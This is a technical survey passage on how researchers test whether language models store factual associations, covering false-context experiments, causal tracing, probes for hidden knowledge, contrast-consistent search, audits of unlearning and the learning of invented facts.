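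Fakepedia uses the least probable objects so that a false answer can be traced to the paragraph. GPT2-XL would almost never guess that Nintendo developed iOS 8, so if it gives that answer, it must have used the paragraph. In a contrast score, choosing such objects would be a mistake because it makes the true object too easy to prefer. The disadvantage in Fakepedia is that a model may reject a paragraph just because it is far-fetched. Monea and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate absurd claims from plausible ones. The text can also contain hints of the truth. For example, the paragraph about iOS 8 mentions iPhones and a partnership between Nintendo and Apple.

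The models had to choose between the true object and the false one in the paragraph. The table shows results for some of the models, all from 2023. The last three columns show how often each model chose the false object.

| Model | True object chosen, no context | Followed paragraph, no instruction to rely on it | Followed paragraph, told to rely on it | Followed two-step paragraph, no instruction |
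|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% | 90% | 92% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.4% | 1% | 22% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.5% | 70% | 84% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 98.9% | 73% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 1% | 28% | 5% |

Without a paragraph, every model that Monea and colleagues tested chose the true object more than 90% of the time. Mistral 7B and GPT-4 Turbo differed by less than one percentage point on this measure, but Mistral followed the false paragraph in 90% of cases and GPT-4 Turbo in 1%, so a difference in what the models had learned cannot explain the gap.

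The question's format also affected the answers. When Monea and colleagues let a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters complete a sentence freely, it gave the paragraph's object 58.9% of the time, compared with 1% in the multiple-choice test. The two-option format can also make a model appear to recall a fact it never learned. A model that had never learned who developed iOS 8, but rejected whatever the paragraph claimed, would have to choose Apple. The results without context make this unlikely for most Fakepedia facts, but a tester who used only false paragraphs could not rule it out.

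### Tracing where an answer came from

Monea and colleagues also looked for signs in the activations that an answer had come from the paragraph or from the weights. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's position separately. Their method, *masked grouped causal tracing*, estimates how much an answer depends on particular activations. It has three steps:

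1. In the clean run, the model reads the paragraph and an unfinished sentence. The researchers record all the activations and the probability, $P$, of the answer that the model gives.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the subject ("iOS 8", for example) with a special token that carries no textual meaning. The probability of the same answer changes to $P_*$, which is usually lower.
3. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted input but reset one group of activations to their values from the clean run. The probability becomes $P_r$.

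The effect of that group is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{P_r - P_*}{P - P_*}$$

If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.10 and restoring the group raises it to 0.35, the restoration recovers 0.25 of the 0.50 lost, so the effect is one half. An earlier version of causal tracing added random noise to the input and restored one activation at a time. Monea and colleagues found that its results were very sensitive to the noise. They instead restored all the layers for a token together, which made the analysis 48 times faster for GPT2-XL.

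When a model departed from the paragraph, the feed-forward parts at the last token of the subject, which earlier research had linked to recalling facts, had a large effect. When the model followed the paragraph, no single part stood out. Monea and colleagues trained a classifier on 18 of these tracing effects to tell whether GPT2-XL had followed the paragraph. They used 4,000 answers, half of each kind, training on 80% and testing on the rest. The classifier was right 92.8% of the time, much more often than one that used only the probabilities from the clean and corrupted runs, which was right 76.3% of the time.

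However, the classifier can't detect that an association is missing. Without a paragraph in the prompt, GPT2-XL could recall every fact in the dataset, including those for which it followed the paragraph when given one. A model can therefore have stored an association even when the effect in the feed-forward parts is weak. The classifier also groups together all answers that depart from the paragraph, whether the model named the true object or something else.

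### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Later models can follow false contexts almost every time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's 1%, because Fakepedia used far-fetched objects and offered the true answer as an option.

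For 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata then told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Claude's rate of following the false sentence fell to 7.6% and GPT-5.5's to 6.1%. An instruction cannot change the weights, so the earlier rates cannot mean that the models lacked the associations. The instruction was less effective for two open-weight models. Llama 4 Maverick still followed the false sentence 50.6% of the time, and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

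Whole passages can be harder to disregard. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used only questions to which a model gave the same answer across several wordings. They gave GPT-5.2 a passage with each question, told it to rely on its own knowledge, and measured how often it kept its answer. It kept the answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. However, the plausible contradictions came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so changing the answer was not always a mistake.

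Changing a few words of the prompt can reverse the result. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open-weight models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". With this wording, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital in 0.0% of cases. When "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaced the question, it preferred the true capital in 95.0%. A tester who tried only the first wording might conclude that the model had learned no capitals.

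As a control, Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the false sentence to "The capital of Poland is *not* London". A model that answers "London" just as often after this sentence is probably repeating a word from the prompt, regardless of what the sentence means. Adding "not" made little difference to the smallest Pythia model they tested (160 million parameters), but in the largest (12 billion) it reduced the share of answers that matched the prompt by 42 percentage points.

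### Known and unknown facts

A model may resist the false claim that the WHO was founded in 1949 because it has learned the correct year, 1948, or because it tends to disregard claims in prompts. To tell which, a tester also needs to use facts the model has not learned, such as the founding year of an obscure sports club. The table gives the expected answer for three simplified kinds of model.

| Fact | Context | Model that follows any context | Model that disregards any context | Model that disregards only what conflicts with a stored association |
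|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | None | True object | True object | True object |
| Known | True | True object | True object | True object |
| Known | False | False object | True object | True object |
| Unknown | None | A guess | A guess | A guess |
| Unknown | True | True object | A guess | True object |
| Unknown | False | False object | A guess | False object |

The rows without context show whether the model knows the fact. A false context for a known fact identifies a model that accepts any claim in its context. If the model resists the false claim, the tester needs to add a context to unknown facts to learn whether it ignores every claim or only those that conflict with a stored association. A true context for a known fact doesn't distinguish these models, because they would all give the same answer.

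The Fakepedia experiments use only known facts, so they fill only two of these rows. Jeripity Venkata's results fill more. In one condition, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer before giving the false sentence. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had answered wrongly without context, and for 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. Part of its resistance therefore seems to come from what it had learned. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence for 98.3% of the questions it had answered wrongly and 98.2% of those it had answered correctly, so its response didn't show whether it could answer the question without context.

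A score of zero can also have different causes. Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models never named the true author of a book, with or without a false context. These models probably lacked the association, or at least could not produce it. Missing associations did not cause Qwen3-14B's zero for capitals, as the change of wording showed.

Counting which answer wins also hides smaller changes. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how far a context moves the probabilities of all the answers. Their *persuasion score* for a context c and a question q is

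$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q) \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

where p(a | q) is the probability of answer a averaged over many contexts. Suppose that on average a model gives 1948 a probability of 0.80, 1949 a probability of 0.05, and all other answers together 0.15. After one false sentence these become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The model still answers 1948, but the score is about 0.56, compared with 0 for a context that changes nothing.

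A question's *susceptibility* is the average of this score over contexts. In a detailed study of one Pythia model, Du and colleagues found that questions tended to be less susceptible when the people, places or other things they asked about appeared more often in the training data.

Familiarity may not be the best predictor of resistance, though. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these properties predict resistance better than a fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite for questions mostly about films and books, where popularity predicted resistance and the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry did not. Few of those facts change, which may explain the disagreement.

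### When resistance is good evidence

Resistance is most informative when the question is open and the model names the true object. A tester shouldn't count every answer that departs from the context as recall, since a model can be wrong in other ways. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones and asked nine models questions about the altered text. When a model got a reasoning question wrong, its answer matched the one from the original article in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. The subjects' names had changed too, however, so the pull toward the original facts was probably weaker than in Fakepedia.

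A tester could give a model several false founding years for the WHO in separate prompts, such as 1949, 1951 and 1963, and ask an open question about the date after each. A model that ignores the prompt but has not learned the date should guess various years. If the model answers 1948 every time, it has very likely learned the association, because no prompt contained that year. If it repeats each false year, the tester learns only that the model follows this kind of prompt.

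A false premise can also test an association that the prompt doesn't mention. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model must accept the premise and retrieve from its weights the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In a related test with yes-or-no questions about causes, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 90% or more when the premise agreed with what they had learned, but close to chance (50%) when the premise contradicted it. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the association is missing, since the model may have the association but fail at the reasoning.

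### Counterfactual probing

Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, uses false variants to judge whether a statement that a model has produced rests on knowledge. The idea is that real knowledge should stay stable when the model meets plausible false versions of it. For a statement s, the method generates a set C of variants that change a name, a date, a number or a causal link. It then obtains the model's confidence in the statement and in each variant, and averages the differences:

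$$\mathrm{Sensitivity}(s) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \left| \mathrm{Conf}(s) - \mathrm{Conf}(c) \right|$$

Feng treats a large difference as a sign of knowledge and a small one as a sign that the model may have made the statement up. In detecting false statements, the method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.816, compared with 0.786 for the best of the other methods Feng tested.

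The formula does not quite measure what the idea requires, because it takes the absolute value of each difference and so ignores which version the model prefers. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in "The WHO was founded in 1948" and 0.2 in the same sentence with 1949. The difference is 0.7 whether the tester starts with the true sentence or the false one, so both get the same high score. This can easily happen, because changing a detail in a false statement may make it true.

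Feng's own examples show the problem. The four false statements that the method flagged had sensitivities between 0.64 and 0.72, including 0.68 for "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988". Feng writes that one of them, about the length of the Nile, was flagged because of "minimal sensitivity", but the table gives it 0.72, the highest of the four. The detector also uses the variance of the confidence scores, combined with sensitivity in a way that Feng doesn't specify, so the F1 score is not clear evidence for the sensitivity rule. Removing the absolute value would show which version the model prefers and turn the measure into a contrast score based on the model's confidence in whole statements.

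## Can a model hold an association that its answers do not show?

Most of the tests so far use only a model's answers or the probabilities behind them. But the network computes many layers of activations before those probabilities, and an association can be present in the activations without much effect on the output. *Hidden knowledge* is knowledge that researchers can read from a model's activations but not from its output probabilities. To show that it exists, they need to measure the knowledge in the activations and in the output probabilities in the same way.

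### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks possible answers. They collect right answers and plausible wrong ones, including different phrasings of each, and form every pair of one right and one wrong answer. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

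$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs, S(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, and the bracket is 1 if the right answer scores higher than the wrong one and 0 otherwise. The full definition, K, averages the result over every wording of the question. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if the right answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

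Suppose a model gives the right answers for the WHO, "1948", "April 1948" and "7 April 1948", probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. It gives the wrong answers, "1949", "1947", "April 1949" and "1950", probabilities of 0.25, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. There are 12 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. "1948" is more probable than all four wrong answers, "April 1948" is more probable than three and "7 April 1948" is more probable than one, so K is 8/12, or 0.67, and K\* is 0. A LAMA-style test would record a success because "1948" is the most probable answer.

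The definition works with any score, so it can be used to compare a model's internal activations with its output. *External* scores use only output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct when asked to judge it. *Internal* scores can use activations. Theirs came from a *probe*, a small classifier trained to take a weighted sum of the model's activations for a question and an answer and convert it into a probability that the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

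### The evidence for hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The answers are hard to guess, and each question has one clear answer. Each model answered every question once by choosing the most likely token at each step, then 1,000 more times by sampling from its probabilities. For 64% of questions, the true answer never came up, so the researchers added it to the candidates. Another language model marked each candidate right or wrong.

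The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap over the best external score was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A 40% gap means that K rises from, for example, 0.50 to 0.70, not that 40% of the facts were hidden.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 randomly sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. This fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where the model had also never generated the true answer in other words and gave it a probability below 0.01.

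The table shows how Gemma scored candidates for the maker of the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
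| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, and "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group". Luck could produce this ranking, since a random ordering of these six answers would put both right ones on top once in 15 tries. But luck is a poor explanation for the results as a whole, because the questions about spouses had more than 200 candidates on average, and a random ordering would rarely put the right answer above all the others.

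The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. P(True) was the best of the three in every comparison and accounts for Llama's small gap, so a better prompt might shrink the gap for the other models too. The probe was also trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores had no training.

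A test that uses no probe, run on larger models, also suggests that a model can hold an association its answers do not show. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the right answer and let them continue. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of more than one token, and 40% to 50% in the two largest models.

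The first token also gives away information about the answer. Someone who has never heard of the composer Conti might still complete "Flor" as "Florence" when asked for his birthplace. As a control, Sok and colleagues compared right first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and to which the models gave about the same probability. The models continued the right ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognized some answers they could not begin unaided. But this doesn't show that a model held the association in every case where the first token corrected an error.

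### What a probe can prove

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate the two. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

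A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it did nearly as well on the random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the activations encode it" and "the probe learned it" as a false dichotomy. They regard probing as an estimate of *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a property T. Any probe gives a lower bound:

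$$I(T; R) \geq H(T) - H_{\mathrm{probe}}(T \mid R)$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and the last term is the probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy. A more accurate probe brings the bound closer to the truth, so on this view researchers should use the best one they can build, however complex. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a different objection, questioning whether success on random labels really comes from the probe alone.

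Pimentel and colleagues are right about information, but a test of a factual association has the narrower aim of finding out whether the model itself holds the association. Suppose a probe is trained on examples that include "The WHO was founded in 1948", labelled true. It could later recognize the sentence from the words alone, and the date would then be stored in the probe, not the model. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by removing training questions that overlapped with the test, so the probe could not rely on memorized answers.

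A probe can still find shortcuts that work on new questions, so a control has to match the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning can help it recover the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only their position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. For founding years, a similar control would shuffle labels among equally common years.

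The probe may also detect the model's uncertainty about a question instead of whether an answer is correct. If the right answers in the training data come mostly from questions the model can answer, and the wrong ones from questions it can't, the probe can succeed by distinguishing between the two kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained theirs mostly on questions the model could probably answer, using its correct first answer and a wrong one sampled later. Ranking answers to the same question also helps, because general uncertainty about the question affects all of them.

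The correct examples used to train the probe were always the model's preferred answers, so the probe may have partly learned to detect what the model is likely to say. But that can't explain the 9% of questions where the probe chose an answer the model never gave.

Even a probe that detects recall may not detect truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored associations, and that models produce some false answers through nearly the same internal steps as true ones. If a model strongly links the WHO with 1946, when countries signed its constitution, a probe might classify 1946 as a recalled fact even when that is the wrong answer.

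Different methods of reading activations can also disagree. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the first token of the right answer in the middle layers of models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used three methods: the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output matrix to an earlier layer; a version that corrects for differences between layers; and a trained probe, which they compared with one trained on random labels. In many failures, all three methods could read the right token, but the model output a different one.

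For most of the models, increasing the right token's support in the final layer was enough to rank it first in most of these failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong. Reading the start of an answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model holds the association than ranking the complete answer, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

Finally, a probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces, and the weights may hold an association that this prompt doesn't bring up. For instance, models sometimes recall a fact in one direction but not the other, so a probe might find nothing for a question about the WHO's founding year and still succeed on a question about which organization began in 1948. A failed probe may also be too simple or read the wrong layer. Probes can show that information is present but not that it is absent, because the inequality above gives only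 a lower bound.

### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier method tried to avoid labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has four steps:

1. Answer each question both ways, for example "Was the WHO founded in 1948? Yes" and "Was the WHO founded in 1948? No".
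2. Record the activations for both versions, and subtract the average for all "Yes" versions and for all "No" versions, so that the last word itself doesn't give the two away.
3. Use a linear probe to turn each set of activations into a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible over all questions:

$$L = \left[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

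The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' output probabilities, adjusted so that both answers came up equally often, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it did not depend on the model answering correctly.

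The main criticism is that properties other than truth can also satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question mentions a year, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, even though the probabilities don't indicate which answers are true.

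The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether film reviews were positive. CCS then did no better than chance on the reviews, and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS learned to predict that opinion.

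CCS also doesn't determine which of its two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some of the correct answers. Many of their tasks, such as classifying reviews, don't test stored facts. CCS is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a particular association, especially when the prompts contain a false context that the probe could pick up instead.

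### What unlearning removes and what it leaves

The same distinction between outputs and activations matters after unlearning, when an association may be suppressed but not removed. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the activations of a model before and after. They use *partial information decomposition*, which divides the information that two sources give about a target into parts. The sources are the original model's activations, B, and the unlearned model's, U. The target, Y, is whether a question belongs to the forget set. Two equations relate the parts:

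$$I(Y; B) = \text{unique to } B + \text{shared}$$

$$I(Y; U) = \text{unique to } U + \text{shared}$$

Goel and colleagues call the part unique to B *unlearned knowledge*, because the original model had it and the new one doesn't. They call the shared part *residual knowledge*. These equations omit a further part, which only the two sources together can provide. If B gives 0.90 bits about the target, U gives 0.30, and 0.25 of this is shared, unlearning has removed 0.65 bits and left 0.25. U's other 0.05 bits are new, perhaps because unlearning changed how the model processes those questions.

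To estimate the shared part, they train one linear probe on each model's final layer to predict the target and penalize the two probes for disagreeing. The shared part is whatever the probes can still predict while giving the same answers.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, whose forget set consists of questions about invented authors. Gradient ascent makes the forget set less probable, and gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set. NPO and SimNPO treat the forget set's answers as examples to avoid. RMU, the method from the WMDP work, shifts the model's activations for text in the forget set. Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one trained only on the retain set.

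| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Remaining (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

NPO and RMU are close on forget quality, but NPO leaves about three times as much residual knowledge. The retrained model serves as a control, and its near-zero result suggests that the forget-set questions can't be identified by their wording, so the higher figures probably come from training on the forget set. Across the three model families tested, residual knowledge correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of attacks that briefly retrain the model, though these attacks have their own problems as a test.

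However, the audit measures whether the activations mark a question as part of the forget set, not whether they contain the answer. The activations might still mark an author's name as familiar after the model has lost every fact about that author. The estimates are also imprecise. By the first equation, the removed and remaining parts should add up to the information in the original model, which is the same in every row. The sums in the table range from 0.63 to 0.89, so some of the differences between methods must come from estimation error.

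### Recovering answers from earlier layers

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the answers themselves. It first proves that a model's activations can contain information that its output does not show. If 1948 and 1949 are the only options and have scores of 2 and 1 before softmax, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probabilities the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A change in the activations that raises every score by the same amount therefore does not show in the output.

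The theorem considers information S, such as the answer to a question, that shifts the activations R along one direction, with random noise of variance τ² along the same direction. If μ is the average position along it for a given S, and Z is the next token, then

$$I(S; R) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu)}{\tau^2}\right) \qquad I(S; Z \mid C) \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu)$$

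Here N(μ) measures how spread out the positions are, C is the text so far, and ε measures how unevenly a step along the direction changes the token scores. If ε is 0, the output contains no information about S, however much the activations contain. A model can therefore hold information that its output does not show, but this does not establish that unlearning methods hide information in this way.

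To test this, Reisizadeh and colleagues left each unlearned model unchanged and trained a new output matrix for each layer to produce the forget set's answers from that layer's activations. They trained each matrix on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%. The matrix can produce an answer in words, which a probe that only classifies cannot do.

One question from a set of news articles asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO and 2000 after unlearning with SimNPO. In both cases, the matrix for layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005.

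On TOFU, almost every method left more recoverable information in the hidden layers than in the output. On the news articles, NPO cut the word-for-word recall score from 56.3 to 0.3, but the new matrices still recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. On questions about dangerous biology, three methods scored almost zero at the output but still leaked substantial content from earlier layers. On short questions about the news, however, the score fell only from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4, so much of the information was still visible in ordinary answers.

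The design makes it hard to tell how much of the recovered information came from the model. For Llama 2 7B, the new matrix has about 131 million numbers (32,000 tokens times 4,096 activations), compared with a few thousand in a simple linear probe, so it can memorize far more. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If the split was random, the matrix was trained on about 16 questions about each author, which could have helped it answer the other four. Running the same procedure on a reference model that was not trained on the forget set would measure this effect, but Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report that comparison.

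The two studies also reached different results on RMU. It left the least residual knowledge in the audit by Goel and colleagues. It also had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on the biology questions, 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But it leaked substantially more than SimNPO or NPO when Reisizadeh and colleagues generated answers from its hidden layers.

The two methods were applied to different models and data, but they also measure different things. The audit checks only the final layer, and only for a sign that a question belongs to the forget set, while the new matrices are used to look for the answer in every layer. RMU may have removed that sign from the final layer and left the answers readable in earlier layers. A tester who had used only the audit might have concluded that the associations were nearly gone.

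## How can one tell that a new association has been learned and not merely repeated?

A model trained on the sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" will soon complete it correctly. It may have learned which city is the capital of Andoria, or only that "Copperton" tends to follow those words. To tell the difference, a tester has to prompt for the fact in ways that differ from the training text. Invented facts like this one also help, because they cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training data. The model from before this training can then serve as a reference model, and any improvement over it must come from the training.

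### Invented facts during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used invented facts to follow learning step by step. They took copies of OLMo, an open model, saved partway through pretraining, and continued training them. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of the training data with passages GPT-4 had written about fictional people, places and events. One passage describes a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon.

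For each of 120 passages, they wrote 15 test sentences and measured the probability the model gave to a short phrase in each, usually at the end. Five sentences tested each of three things:

- Wording: the sentence is copied from the passage, such as one saying that Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership".
- Paraphrase: the sentence says the same thing in other words, so that Mars "experienced substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership".
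- Composition: the sentence follows only from several parts of the passage together, such as one about how the new government sped up the Martian transition to democracy.

The log probability of the missing phrase jumped each time the model trained on the passage, then fell as training continued on other text. The jump was largest when the test used the passage's exact wording, smaller when it used a paraphrase, and smallest when it required combining facts from the passage. A test that reuses a training sentence therefore overstates how much the model has learned.

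Some models saw the same passage ten times, while others saw ten differently worded versions of it. With varied versions, the gap between exact wording and paraphrase almost disappeared. Models that saw identical copies made larger jumps on all three kinds of test but forgot faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups had gained about the same amount.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain was left t steps after its peak:

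$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\mathrm{peak}+t} - \ell_{\mathrm{before}}}{\ell_{\mathrm{peak}} - \ell_{\mathrm{before}}}$$

where ℓ is the log probability of the missing phrase. If it was −8 before training, −5 at the peak and −6 some time later, the model has kept two thirds of the gain. This fraction fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, the slope with varied versions was 0.21 for wording, 0.23 for paraphrase and 0.15 for composition. So the model was slowest to gain the ability to combine facts, but also slowest to lose it. (This held in five of the six comparisons they made.) The timing of a test matters too, since one run straight after training may find associations that have faded a few thousand steps later.

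These measurements compare the model with an earlier version of itself but don't test whether it favors the true phrase over a false one. The paraphrase above still mentions Mars and political change, so a model would also improve on it if it had learned only that "Zorgon" tends to appear in text about Martian politics.

### Words that occur together

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tried to separate these two kinds of learning in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They made up 20 pairs of linked facts with randomly generated names, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They finetuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on one of two kinds of text.

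The first kind stated each fact outright in ten different wordings, while the second only implied it. With real cities, a passage of the second kind might say that London is colored red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is colored green. The reader has to work out that the capital is Paris. The colors change from passage to passage, so they are no use by themselves.

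To see what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues used two contrast scores:

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o' \mid s, r)} \qquad \text{negation ratio} = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s, \neg r)}$$

The comparison ratio divides the true object's probability by that of another object of the same type. The negation ratio divides the true object's probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". If a model has learned only which words go together, the comparison ratio should be high, but the negation ratio should be close to 1 because the two prompts contain nearly the same words. Suppose a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.90 after the first prompt and 0.88 after the second, and gives another city 0.001 after the first. The comparison ratio is then 900 and the negation ratio is 1.02.

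The models trained on stated facts showed this pattern. For those trained on implied facts, both ratios were clearly above 1.

A negation ratio near 1 is ambiguous on its own, because models often mishandle "not" even with facts they have learned well. The second group of models, which started from the same weights and was tested on the same negated prompts, serves as a control. It shows that these prompts can detect the difference when there is one.

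Questions that require some reasoning gave a similar result. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 7B.

| Question | Example | Trained on stated facts | Trained on implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 95.0% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 53.1% | 98.8% |
| Reverse | Which city is famous for its lion? | 49.9% | 92.5% |
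| Indirect | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| Two-step | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 36.2% | 81.2% |

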